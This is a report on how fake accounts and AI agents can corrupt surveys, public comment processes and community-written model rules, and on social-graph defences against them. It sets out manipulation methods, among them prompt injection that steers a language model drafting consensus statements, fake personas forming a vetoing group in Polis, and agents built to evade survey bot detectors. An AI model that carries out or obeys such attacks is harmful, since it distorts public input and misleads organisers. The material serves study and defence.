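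The companies are more confident. Gordon, a staff researcher at Prolific who signed the reply to Westwood, calls the threat overblown in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, calls it "more hypothetical than empirical" for now, but admits that the capability is real and will improve. He says the company uses bank-standard identity checks, more than 50 screening checks and, since February 2026, software that watches for non-human behaviour throughout a study. CloudResearch reports that it can detect AI respondents with 100% accuracy under current conditions. It has also backed a $50,000 contest, run independently by MIT, to build an agent that evades detection. An open contest is better evidence than an internal test because the people trying to break the system did not design it.

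Some in the industry think the companies' older problem with human respondents is still larger than their problem with bots. Leib Litman of CloudResearch told the Association for Psychological Science, in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, that much of what looks like bot activity comes from people abroad who fill in surveys for money, often with poor English. He found social networks where they trade advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker numbers for sale. The trade in accounts matters more for Sybil attacks than these people's English does, because a buyer who already has an account gains a Sybil with a real history, which Rothschild and colleagues say an artificial respondent would struggle to build.

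### How many respondents are AI?

Two teams tried to measure this in 2026 and got rather different numbers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. More than 16% of the humans failed some of the tests, so the team kept only the five that nearly all the humans passed and many of the agents failed. The best single test was based on typing, including speed, rhythm and patterns of pasting. They then ran the survey on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 people on each.

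| Source of respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Failing a test does not prove that an agent took the survey, because people at home look things up and paste text, which people in the supervised sessions had less chance to do. Prolific's 6.0% failure rate is not statistically distinguishable from the rate among people tested in person. Mechanical Turk's rate is far too high to be explained by looking things up and pasting text. AI developers have long used Mechanical Turk to find raters, though it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July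 2026.

The lower estimate comes from a preprint led by Prolific's Andrew Gordon, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. His team recruited 5,200 people through 10 platforms and flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk, but 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged answers were poor, which suggested old-fashioned scripts. AI agents that the team had take the survey did better than humans on most measures of quality. The team concluded that careless or dishonest people damage survey data more than agents do.

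Prolific funded the study and built its detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, in a trial the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. But Westwood, who had declined an invitation to join the project, objected that outsiders cannot check this because Prolific has not given them access to the detector. The study used participants with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the gap between its results and those of Zhang and colleagues. Both teams agree that Mechanical Turk is by far the worst and that Prolific is among the cleanest.

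Even at the lower estimate of one per cent, a 1,599-person poll would include 16 AI respondents, which is within Westwood's range for reversing a close result if all 16 push the same way. Respondents who only want the fee have no reason to do that. An audit that finds few AI respondents under ordinary conditions also doesn't show what will happen when a survey is worth attacking.

The cost argument has a similar weakness, because someone who wants to influence a policy is not trying to make money from survey fees. Zhang and colleagues invited outside experts to build agents that could beat their tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey's contents. A seventh designer knew every test and could practise against them, and that agent was never caught, though its designer did not try to beat the reCAPTCHA test. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, against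 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody could make money this way. But at that price, the 52 fakes needed to reverse the widest lead in Westwood's polls would cost about $324 to run, before the cost of the accounts. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, is therefore a bigger obstacle than the running cost.

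Uncoordinated fake responses can also bias a survey, especially one about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the suspect answers lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22. A developer that asks the public how models should behave could collect some answers written by models, and those answers may lean in a common direction even if nobody intended it.

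These studies looked for signs that software had produced the answers, and did not count Sybils directly. Someone who types answers by hand under five identities passes every test. Meanwhile, many real people use chatbots for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text, or did both, on an open question. Even if every participant was a different real person, some of the answers may have reflected a chatbot's views more than the participants' own.

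### What has happened in open consultations

Open consultations have no recruiter, so anyone can comment. Governments have run them online for two decades, and their record is the best available guide to what happens when some of those commenting have a reason to cheat. The largest case is the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, put the total at more than 20 million comments and attribute most of them to a bot farm.

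The New York Attorney General's investigation, which reported in 2021, found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake and that they came from both sides. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments against the rule, largely by using real people's names without their consent. A college student submitted about 7.7 million in favour of it, using software that made up the names. Investigators can detect stolen names by asking the people named whether they wrote the comments. They can't do this with invented people, so they have to check whether any record of the person exists.

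In August 2026, Bloomberg found signs of stolen names in a consultation on the Trump administration's proposed rule changes for 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts many Americans hold through their employers. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarised the investigation. Nearly 12,000 comments in favour followed five templates and carried no signature or personal details beyond a name. More than 30,000 opposing comments gave a name along with a city, state or email address. Bloomberg tried to reach dozens of the supposed supporters, and in five cases they or their relatives denied sending the comment. The New Republic reported that one comment from May bore the name of a woman who had died in December.

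The shared templates and missing details make it likely that the 12,000 comments had a common source, but five denials do not prove that all of them were fake. Honest campaigns also use templates, so templates alone would be weak evidence. Bloomberg asked more than two dozen firms and groups that supported the rule but did not find out who was responsible.

*Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes comments sent to Ohio regulators opposing renewable energy in the names of people who either had not authorised them or did not exist. It also reports that the regulators had done little about the problem.

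An attacker could inflate the public comment total on regulations.gov, the website where most US agencies collect comments, without inventing any names. The form asked anyone who attached a file how many people it represented, accepted any number up to 999,999, and added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a land-management proposal, where the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The form let one participant choose their own weight, w, in the formula for an attacker's share, so an attacker did not need to pay for extra identities.

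Reporters cited the inflated total of 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal research grants as a measure of public interest, when the site had published about 165,000. Marcum and Haddad also compared the numbers of comments received and published for a random sample of 300 earlier proposals. Most matched closely, but the site listed 656,575 comments received and 4 published for a maintenance order on one model of aircraft. They could not prove that anyone had inflated that number, but they could think of no other explanation. The agency that runs the site removed the question on September 4, 2026, without correcting the old totals.

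A consultation can receive far more comments than it publishes without any fraud. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes one representative letter for each mass campaign, so a consultation on water rules listed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 published. Treating the difference as fraud would discount thousands of people who had signed a form letter.

AI played little visible part in these 2026 cases. The 401(k) comments came from five templates, and inflating the counter took a single number. Yet machine-written comments could already pass as human in 2019, when Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, sent 1,001 of them to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. The text generator he used was primitive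 by today's standards. Fake campaigns have probably stayed crude because crude methods still work, but the next one could give each of 12,000 invented supporters a different argument and life story at little extra cost. Investigators could then no longer look for shared templates, which exposed the 401(k) comments.

### Does it matter how many people commented?

Officials can reasonably answer much of this by saying that American agencies do not put their rules to a vote. Marcum and Paine, who have both handled public comments in government, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies should consider the substance of each distinct argument. If one person points out that a rule would bankrupt rural hospitals, the agency should consider the point, and 10,000 copies of the letter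 add nothing to it. On this view, mass fake comments waste time but should not change the result.

Some of the feedback that AI developers collect is also protected, because they can check it themselves. Suppose someone tells OpenAI that its model refuses to discuss a common medicine. An engineer can ask the model about the medicine and see whether it refuses. If it does, the report is just as useful even if it came from a fake account. Another 500 reports of the same fault might affect how soon OpenAI fixes it, but not whether the fault exists. OpenAI lists public reports of confusing wording and bad behaviour among the recurring sources of changes to the Spec, and most of these reports can be checked in the same way.

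When OpenAI asks whether people would rather have a blunt answer or a gentle one, the finding is the number of people who choose each, so fake choices make it wrong. Engineers have no separate fact to check it against. A rulemaking agency can protect itself by checking the facts in the comments it receives, but that defence fails for ratings, rankings and votes, which are most of what developers collect when they say they are consulting the public.

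It can also fail where participants supply reasons. In one method of drafting changes from the collective alignment survey, a researcher first read participants' explanations, much as an official reads comments. But OpenAI then used a model to judge whether the explanations supported each proposed change, which made the number of supporters matter again. The automated alternative selected changes that brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. With either method, a group of fake participants could have helped a proposal without contributing any good arguments.

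Personal testimony is even harder to separate from the identity of the person giving it. A comment such as "I am a carer, and the chatbot's advice put my mother at risk" gives a developer a reason to act only if the carer exists. A single invented comment like this can mislead a reader, even one who isn't tallying comments. Agencies have the same problem because people often tell them how a rule would hurt their family or business, and a language model can write such stories as easily as arguments.

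Finally, someone has to read the comments to decide which arguments are new. Marcum and Paine found that regulations.gov published an average of 1.52 million comments on proposed rules each year from 2016 to 2025, up from about 279,000 a year between 2008 and 2015. They warn that huge totals can obscure the few comments with information that would improve a rule. Software can group identical letters, but a person or another language model would have to read 12,000 differently worded comments that each raise a slightly different point. An attacker could therefore make honest comments hard to find without having to outvote anyone.

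## How exposed are model rules written by a community?

When a community writes rules for a model, participants propose the rules as well as vote on them, whereas in a survey the organiser writes the questions. Someone with many fake personas can therefore add proposals, vote down other people's, and use up time that honest participants would have spent on better proposals.

### The public constitution of 2023

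The main example of model rules written by a community is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. As far as the team knew, it produced the first language model trained on principles that members of the public had written together.

The 1,002 recruits matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. Screening questions excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a pilot without screening had produced poor data. In the main text of its paper, Anthropic reports no check for duplicate or automated participants. It also shows opinion groups of 708 and 386 people, a total of 92 more than it recruited, without explaining the difference. The cause may be innocent, since Polis, the voting platform, normally identifies participants by a browser cookie, so anyone who clears their cookies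 can be counted twice, as Gelauff (2026) notes in *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis consultations.

The team started the discussion with 21 statements of its own. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Moderators then cut the pool to 275 statements by removing duplicates and anything hateful, unintelligible or irrelevant, including rules that training could not implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity."

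To turn votes into a constitution, the team ranked the statements by how well they did in every opinion group. It took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The last statement included scored 0.723 out of 1. Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and one written by the company. They did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who chatted with both saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It declined more often to give political opinions, but it was more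 likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These differences fit the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, but the team had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, still listed that question as uninvestigated. An attacker who got a rule accepted could not be sure how much it would change the model.

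Anthropic and OpenAI write their current rules themselves, but the 2023 method can still serve as a template for anyone who wants the public to write a model's rules.

### How Polis finds agreement across groups

Under the experiment's scoring, a statement could win majority support and still be left out of the constitution. If 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one had supported a statement, about 69% of all participants would have been in favour, but it would have scored only 0.19, too low to be included. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment, but its description of the process as "a kind of rule by the majority" is not quite accurate. Because the scoring protects minorities, an attacker can exploit it by using fake personas to create a minority group.

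Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the platform they helped to build reaches such a score:

1. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass.
2. Polis puts the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
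3. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, turns the table into a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike land near one another.
4. A clustering method called k-means divides the map into groups. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that best separates people from those outside their own group.
5. For each statement, Polis estimates the chance that a member of each group would agree, and multiplies the estimates together.

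Small and colleagues call the result group-aware consensus, and Polis's documentation calls it group-informed consensus. For a statement c and a set of groups G, it is

C(c) = ∏ P(g, c), multiplied over every group g in G

where

P(g, c) = (1 + number in g who agree) / (2 + number in g who vote)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

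A consultation in Taiwan about Uber shows what the rule is for. The 1,238 participants who voted often enough split into a group that supported Uber and a group that opposed it. If statements had been ranked by popularity, a large enough group could have filled the list by itself. The score instead favored points that both groups accepted, such as requiring drivers to carry liability insurance.

### An invented group with a veto

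Suppose a statement has 80% support in each of two groups, so it scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If an attacker's fake personas then form a third group with only 5% support, the score falls to 0.64 × 0.05, or about 0.03, even though no honest participant has changed their mind.

The third group can be small, because the formula multiplies the groups' estimates without weighting them by size. *Group Informed Consensus*, by The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation behind Polis, presents this as a deliberate feature that lets "even a single small group united in opposition" keep a statement's score down. The table below assumes that 1,000 honest participants in two equal groups all vote on a statement, that 80% of each group support it, and that every fake persona votes against it.

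| Fakes | Score if they form their own group | Score if they land in one of the real groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.53 |

The fakes' influence therefore depends almost entirely on whether the clustering gives them a group of their own. Five fakes among 1,000 people probably would not get one. They would add little to the overall variation in votes, so they might barely show up on the map, and they would also need three groups to fit the map better than two. Neither Small and colleagues nor Gelauff tested how many fakes it would take. The number is probably lower when honest participants mostly agree, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, because the clearest division in the data may then be between them and a bloc of fakes who vote alike.

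It should also be lower in small consultations, which are common. The median consultation in Gelauff's collection had 332 participants. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a round of voting on vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation programme, with 104 online participants. Eighteen added fakes would have made up about 15% of the total.

An invented group can block a statement but cannot secure a high score for one that real groups reject. If only 30% of each real group support a proposal, its score stays below 0.09 even when every fake persona approves it. Blocking can still help an attacker's own proposal indirectly. Anthropic's team took the top-ranked statements, so each one that dropped out made room for one ranked lower.

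Fakes can also do damage without forming a group. Polis participants rarely vote on every statement, and in Anthropic's experiment the 38,252 votes on 275 statements average at most 139 per statement. If the smaller group voted in proportion to its size, it would have supplied about 49 of these. Suppose 42 of the 49 agreed and the estimate for the larger group was 0.90. The statement would score 0.90 × 43/51 = 0.759 and be included. Three fakes who disagreed with this statement but otherwise voted like members of the smaller group would lower the score to 0.90 × 43/54 = 0.717, just under the cut-off. This works only on borderline statements, but it takes very few accounts, and a fake that votes on all 275 statements casts about eight times as many votes as the average participant.

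### Would limits on the groups prevent this?

Polis limits the number of groups, but fake personas could still form an extra one because the limit is rarely reached. Gelauff found that the limit was five in every consultation studied, while Polis reported two groups in 75% of them and three in another 17.5%. Small and colleagues describe no minimum group size. Their seven-vote threshold applies to individuals, and software can cast seven votes in seconds.

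Organisers could rule out a third group by fixing the number of groups at two, but Polis might then redraw those two. If the fakes were numerous and distinctive enough to create the main division on the map, all the honest participants could end up in one group and the fakes in the other. The statement with 80% honest support would then score 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

A minimum group size would help more. If a group had to contain a tenth of all participants to count, an attacker facing 1,000 honest people would need about 111 fakes to create one. But the minimum would also take the veto away from any real minority smaller than a tenth, and protecting small groups is a major reason for using this score. Some voting rules limit the influence of fakes in other ways.

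The number of groups is also unstable when nobody is attacking. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 consultations, usually increasing. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated groups are better, but could not reproduce the original ones from Polis's exported data. An outsider who suspects that an invented group changed a result may therefore be unable to check. Anthropic avoided much of this problem by publishing its anonymised votes and the code that produced the constitution.

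The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, is fairly relaxed about manipulation. In *Gaming Polis*, it writes that many methods "would be trivial to detect in the underlying data" and that most organisations need not worry. It discusses defences against botnets privately with clients who do need to worry. Its confidence is reasonable for crude attacks, since fakes must vote alike to form a group and a tight cluster of near-identical voters is easy to spot. But members of a real campaign also vote alike, and the Project rightly says that a large turnout from one camp is not cheating. An attacker can also make fakes harder to detect by adding some random variation to each one's votes, though this may blur the group.

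### Evidence from Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest system that rewards agreement across divides. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X publishes those that raters with different outlooks find helpful. Meta and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm.

Community Notes places raters on a scale instead of sorting them into groups. As Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the algorithm models the rating that user u gives note n as

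r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the user's own leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term is large when the user's bias, f_u, matches the note's, f_n. Praise from people who share a note's bias therefore raises the last term, whereas i_n rises when people on both sides praise the note. The basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

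Truong and colleagues ran X's public code on simulated ratings, because nobody knows real raters' motives. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, in a pattern copied from X's data. Some raters behaved normally except that they marked down notes they thought helpful enough to publish.

When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published none of the helpful notes, and every note it did publish was unhelpful. X's algorithm filters out bad raters by discarding anyone whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked while bad raters were few, but above about 12% they changed so many decisions that their own ratings looked accurate. Any defence based on participants' agreement with the crowd has this weakness once fakes make up enough of the crowd.

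Raters who targeted only notes with a particular slant began to have a visible effect when they made up about 5% of all raters. At about 20%, they suppressed every helpful note with that slant and left the rest almost untouched. The attack was easier when honest raters were polarised or rated mainly one side's notes. Depending on these conditions, suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters.

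These thresholds come from simulated people who behave as the algorithm assumes, and even without bad raters the simulated system failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes. The number of fake accounts needed to reach a given percentage also depends on how many honest people take part. X's data covered about 1.15 million raters, so an attacker would need about 61,000 fakes to reach 5%, although one who concentrated on one topic might need fewer. In a consultation with 1,000 honest participants, 53 fakes would make up 5% of the total and 250 would make up 20%.

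The targeted attack cut the share of targeted notes that got published from around 20% to around 1%, a drop that an organiser watching for sudden changes might notice. But a one-off consultation on model rules has no earlier publication rate for comparison.

### Flooding the pool and steering the moderators

Polis decides which statement to show next partly by lottery. Small and colleagues give each statement a weight of

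[a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

where a and p are the estimated shares of people who agree and pass, E measures how strongly the statement helps to place people on the map, and S is its number of votes so far. The last factor gives new statements a chance. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and to 3 after ten.

This bonus also helps an attacker who floods the pool, because each junk statement starts with an advantage over older ones. Gelauff calculates that a new statement is about ten times as likely to appear as one with 20 evenly split votes. Honest participants don't vote enough to make up for a larger pool, since across the consultations 10% more statements went with only about 2% more votes per person. If that relationship held during an attack, doubling the pool would leave each statement with about 57% of the votes it would otherwise have had, so it would take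 fewer fake personas to change its score.

Fakes who vote early can also bury a rival statement. With E held constant, a statement that ten people have all supported is 121 times as likely to appear as one that ten people have all opposed. After 30 votes, the ratio is 961. A statement that meets ten fakes first may therefore reach few honest participants. (A bug made Polis choose statements with equal probability from March 2025 to July 2026, so early votes did not have this effect during that period.)

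Moderation is the usual way to handle junk statements. About half of the consultations for which Gelauff knew the policy used strict moderation, where participants see a statement only after a moderator approves it. This spares participants the junk, but moderators still have to read it all. They may fall behind and approve honest proposals too late to get many votes. Anthropic's rule that participants must cast 30 votes before making their first proposal slows people much more than software.

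Moderators also make choices that an attacker can try to steer. An attacker who submits a slanted version of a popular idea early may lead moderators to reject a fairer version later as a duplicate. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis depends on benevolent moderators. Gelauff's data give some reason to think that most moderators act in good faith. The statements that moderators rejected had drawn more passes than comparable statements but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that moderators were removing confusing proposals more than unpopular ones. Steering would still be hard to trace, because Polis does not tell participants whether a moderator rejected their statement and its exported data do not record when moderators made their decisions.

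Anthropic's team also made flooding less effective by merging statements that expressed the same idea, so repetition could not give an idea extra weight in the constitution.

### Text aimed at the model that writes the summary

Anthropic's researchers merged and reworded the public's statements by hand. Some newer consultations instead have a language model read what participants wrote and draft a statement that the group can accept. A participant can then try prompt injection, submitting text that the model treats as an instruction rather than an opinion.

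Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested attacks on AI-written consensus statements, using opinions from a British experiment in which small groups discussed policy questions. They took 62 questions that began with "Should", each with three to six written opinions, and replaced one opinion with an attack. Some attacks contained orders, and others cited false experts, invented statistics, appealed to emotion or claimed that agreement was impossible. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) wrote consensus statements with and without the attack. The researchers compared whether the statements agreed with the policy, disagreed with it or were ambiguous.

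All three models were vulnerable, most of all when the group was evenly divided, which is also when polls and ratings are most exposed. Giving orders or claiming that agreement was impossible tended to work better than appealing to emotion or citing false statistics, though the effects varied widely.

Gudiño and colleagues then built a three-layer defence. A filter flagged 99.31% of the attack texts and none of the genuine opinions. A second model reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, so that the summarising model never received the original wording. Finally, the researchers trained the summarising model to follow the balance of opinion.

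The first two layers gave inconsistent results on their own and sometimes did worse than no defence. With all three layers, attacks that pushed against a group's clear view no longer changed the result, but the defended model still often read evenly divided groups as agreeing or disagreeing. It also made mistakes when there was no attack, changing its reading of the group less than 20% of the time for most balances of opinion, but 55% to 80% of the time for groups that leaned moderately against a policy.

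The filter's high score is probably a best case, because it faced a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to get past it. The models' vulnerability may be a worst case, because they were small and each attack replaced between a sixth and a third of the opinions. In a consultation with 1,000 participants, one hostile comment would be a much smaller part of what the model read, and current frontier models may be better at ignoring instructions inside it.

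This attack needs only one accepted participant, who may be a real person with a single account, so a perfect check for duplicates would not stop it. Fake personas would mainly give the attacker more attempts, each worded differently. It is safer to let a language model sort and group the comments while people write the final rules and check them against the original votes, which is close to what Anthropic's team did in 2023.

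## How do social-graph defences work, and what do they guarantee?

Because fake accounts (Sybils) are easy to create but their links to real users (attack edges) are hard to form, social-graph defences can limit how many Sybils get in, or how much they can do once they are in. None of these defences is guaranteed to keep out every Sybil or to identify every one.

Social-graph defences work only if a link means more than a click on a "follow" button. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) described the first such defence, which counted only links between people, such as colleagues or relatives, who trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. Each pair agrees on a secret key outside the system, for example by phone. Suppose Alice trusts Malory, an attacker. Malory can pass the key to 10,000 Sybils, but any message that uses it still reaches Alice over the same link. The number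 of attack edges, g, therefore depends on how many honest people the attackers fool, not on how many Sybils they create.

### The bottleneck between honest accounts and Sybils

As Sybils multiply behind the same attack edges, the graph becomes easier to split in two. Conductance measures this. For a group of accounts S,

conductance of S = (links from S to the rest of the graph) / (sum of the number of links each member of S has)

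The conductance of the whole graph is the lowest conductance of any group whose members' connection counts add up to at most half of the graph's total. A low value means that the graph has a bottleneck.

In *SoK*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues examined whether other features of a social network would expose Sybils as well as the bottleneck does. They imagined an attacker who copies the honest network exactly with fake accounts. The copy has the same mix of popular and obscure accounts even with no attack edges. With one attack edge, the longest distance between any two accounts only roughly doubles. The tendency of a person's friends to know one another may fall, but it varies so much between real networks that the change would be hard to notice. Hiding the bottleneck is much harder, because the number of attack edges needed grows with the size of the honest network.

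A bottleneck does not show which side is honest, since the attacker can make both sides look the same. Yu explains in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that a defence must therefore start from a trust seed, an account known to be honest. Users who run the check themselves can each start from their own account, but an organiser who runs it centrally has to choose one or more seeds.

Finding the worst bottleneck in a large graph exactly is impractical, so most of these defences use random walks instead.

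### Random walks and mixing time

The graph below has the same links as an example in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues. It has five honest accounts (A to E), four Sybils (W to Z) and one attack edge, between E and W. A walk starts at A or D with equal probability and follows a random link at each step.

| Account | Linked to | Chance that the walk is there after four steps | Chance in the long run |
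|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 20.2% | 12.5% |
| B | A, C, E | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| C | A, B | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| D | A, E | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| E | B, D, W | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| W (Sybil) | E, X, Y | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| X (Sybil) | W, Y, Z | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Y (Sybil) | W, X, Z | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Z (Sybil) | X, Y | 1.9% | 8.3% |

After four steps, the walk is on a Sybil only 15% of the time, because it can reach the Sybils only through the link from E to W. In the long run this rises to 46%, and the chance of being on a given account depends only on how many links that account has, regardless of where the walk began.

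Mixing time is the number of steps a walk needs to get close to these long-run chances. Without the attack edge, a walk among the five honest accounts would be within three percentage points of its long-run chances after four steps. With the Sybils attached, the bottleneck slows mixing, and the chances for some accounts are still about ten points off after four steps.

A graph with n accounts is fast mixing if its mixing time stays below some fixed multiple of log n as n grows. Random walks of this length are short, since the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. The guarantees of SybilGuard and its successor, SybilLimit, assume that the honest region is fast mixing.

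Short walks also tend to stay among honest accounts. Yu and colleagues proved that a walk of L steps from a random honest account crosses an attack edge with probability at most gL/n, where g is the number of attack edges and n is the number of honest accounts. With a million honest accounts and 100 attack edges, this limit is 0.1% for a walk of 10 steps and 19% for a walk of 1,906 steps, the length SybilGuard needed in a simulation of that size.

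### SybilGuard

SybilGuard lets any honest account, called the verifier, decide whether to accept another account without a central organiser. It uses random routes instead of ordinary random walks. Each account randomly chooses in advance which outgoing link a route will take after arriving by each incoming link. Once two routes cross a link in the same direction, they therefore follow the same path from then on.

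The check works as follows:

1. Each account sends a route of L steps along each of its links. It registers a public key, which serves as a name that nobody else can use, with every account on the way.
2. The verifier compares its own routes with the newcomer's. Where two routes cross, the account at the crossing confirms that the newcomer registered there.
3. The verifier accepts the newcomer if most of its own routes meet at least one of the newcomer's.

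Honest routes meet because of the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Similarly, two accounts that each pick about √n of the n honest accounts at random have a good chance of picking one in common. A route reaches a new, effectively random account about once per mixing time, so it needs on the order of √n·log n steps to reach √n of them.

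A Sybil's route can meet an honest verifier's route in the honest region only if it first crosses an attack edge. Because routes merge, all routes that enter through the same attack edge follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each account on that path has one registration slot for each of a route's L steps, so at most L Sybils can register there. With g attack edges, the verifier accepts at most gL Sybils, however many the attacker creates. This limit fails if most of the verifier's own routes cross into the Sybil region, where the attacker controls which routes they meet.

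Yu and colleagues simulated a social network of a million honest accounts with an average of 24 links each. About 100 attackers could create 2,500 attack edges by each befriending 25 people. With that many attack edges, a random honest account accepted another 99.8% of the time. The cap failed for 0.2% of honest accounts, mostly those next to several attack edges.

These figures are less reassuring than they sound because the cap was so high. With routes of 1,906 steps, 2,500 attack edges could let in almost 4.8 million Sybils, nearly five for every honest account. Honest accounts are guaranteed a majority only with fewer than about 525 attack edges.

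### SybilLimit

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaces SybilGuard's long routes with many short ones. Each account sends out r routes of about 10 steps and registers only at the last link of each. Every route uses new random pairings between incoming and outgoing links. A newcomer passes the first part of the check if one of its last links is also one of the verifier's last links.

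Alvisi and colleagues give a simplified version of the calculation. If a network has m links and two accounts each pick √m of them at random, the chance that they have at least one in common is

1 − (1 − 1/√m)^√m ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

If each account picks twice as many, the chance rises to about 98%. In the million-account simulation of SybilLimit, each account used 10,000 routes on a network with about 10.9 million links. SybilLimit counts each direction of a link separately, and with these numbers two honest accounts would fail to match about 1% of the time.

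Sybils get fewer opportunities to match. For each set of pairings, one attack edge lets the attacker register at no more than L last links in the honest region, or rL links over all r sets. Each of the verifier's r last links has a 1 in 2m chance of matching any particular one of these. The expected number of matches per attack edge is therefore at most

r × rL / 2m

SybilLimit sets r to a fixed multiple of √m, so r²/m is constant. The number of Sybils admitted this way therefore grows only in proportion to L, which is of order log n.

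Some of the verifier's own routes will still cross an attack edge, and the attacker can make those match any number of Sybils. To limit the damage, the verifier counts how many newcomers it has admitted through the last link of each route. It refuses a newcomer if every matching link has already reached a ceiling. In the simulations, the ceiling was four times the average count or four times log r, whichever was higher.

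| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Most Sybils accepted per attack edge | order √n·log n | order log n |
| The cap holds while attack edges stay well below | √n/log n | n/log n |
| Sybils accepted per attack edge, with a million honest accounts | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges needed for Sybils to equal honest accounts | about 500 | about 100,000 |

The last two rows come from simulations on an artificial network. On a co-authorship network of 106,002 researchers, which mixes more slowly, SybilLimit accepted about 20 Sybils per attack edge. On samples of 100 accounts, it still accepted 10 to 20 per attack edge, so ten attack edges could let in as many Sybils as there are honest accounts.

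### What SybilLimit's theorem promises

The theorem assumes that the honest region is fast mixing and that the number of attack edges is well below n/log n. The designer chooses two small error rates, ε and δ. The theorem then guarantees that at least (1 − ε)n honest accounts will each, with probability at least 1 − δ, accept at least (1 − ε)n honest accounts and at most order log n Sybils per attack edge.

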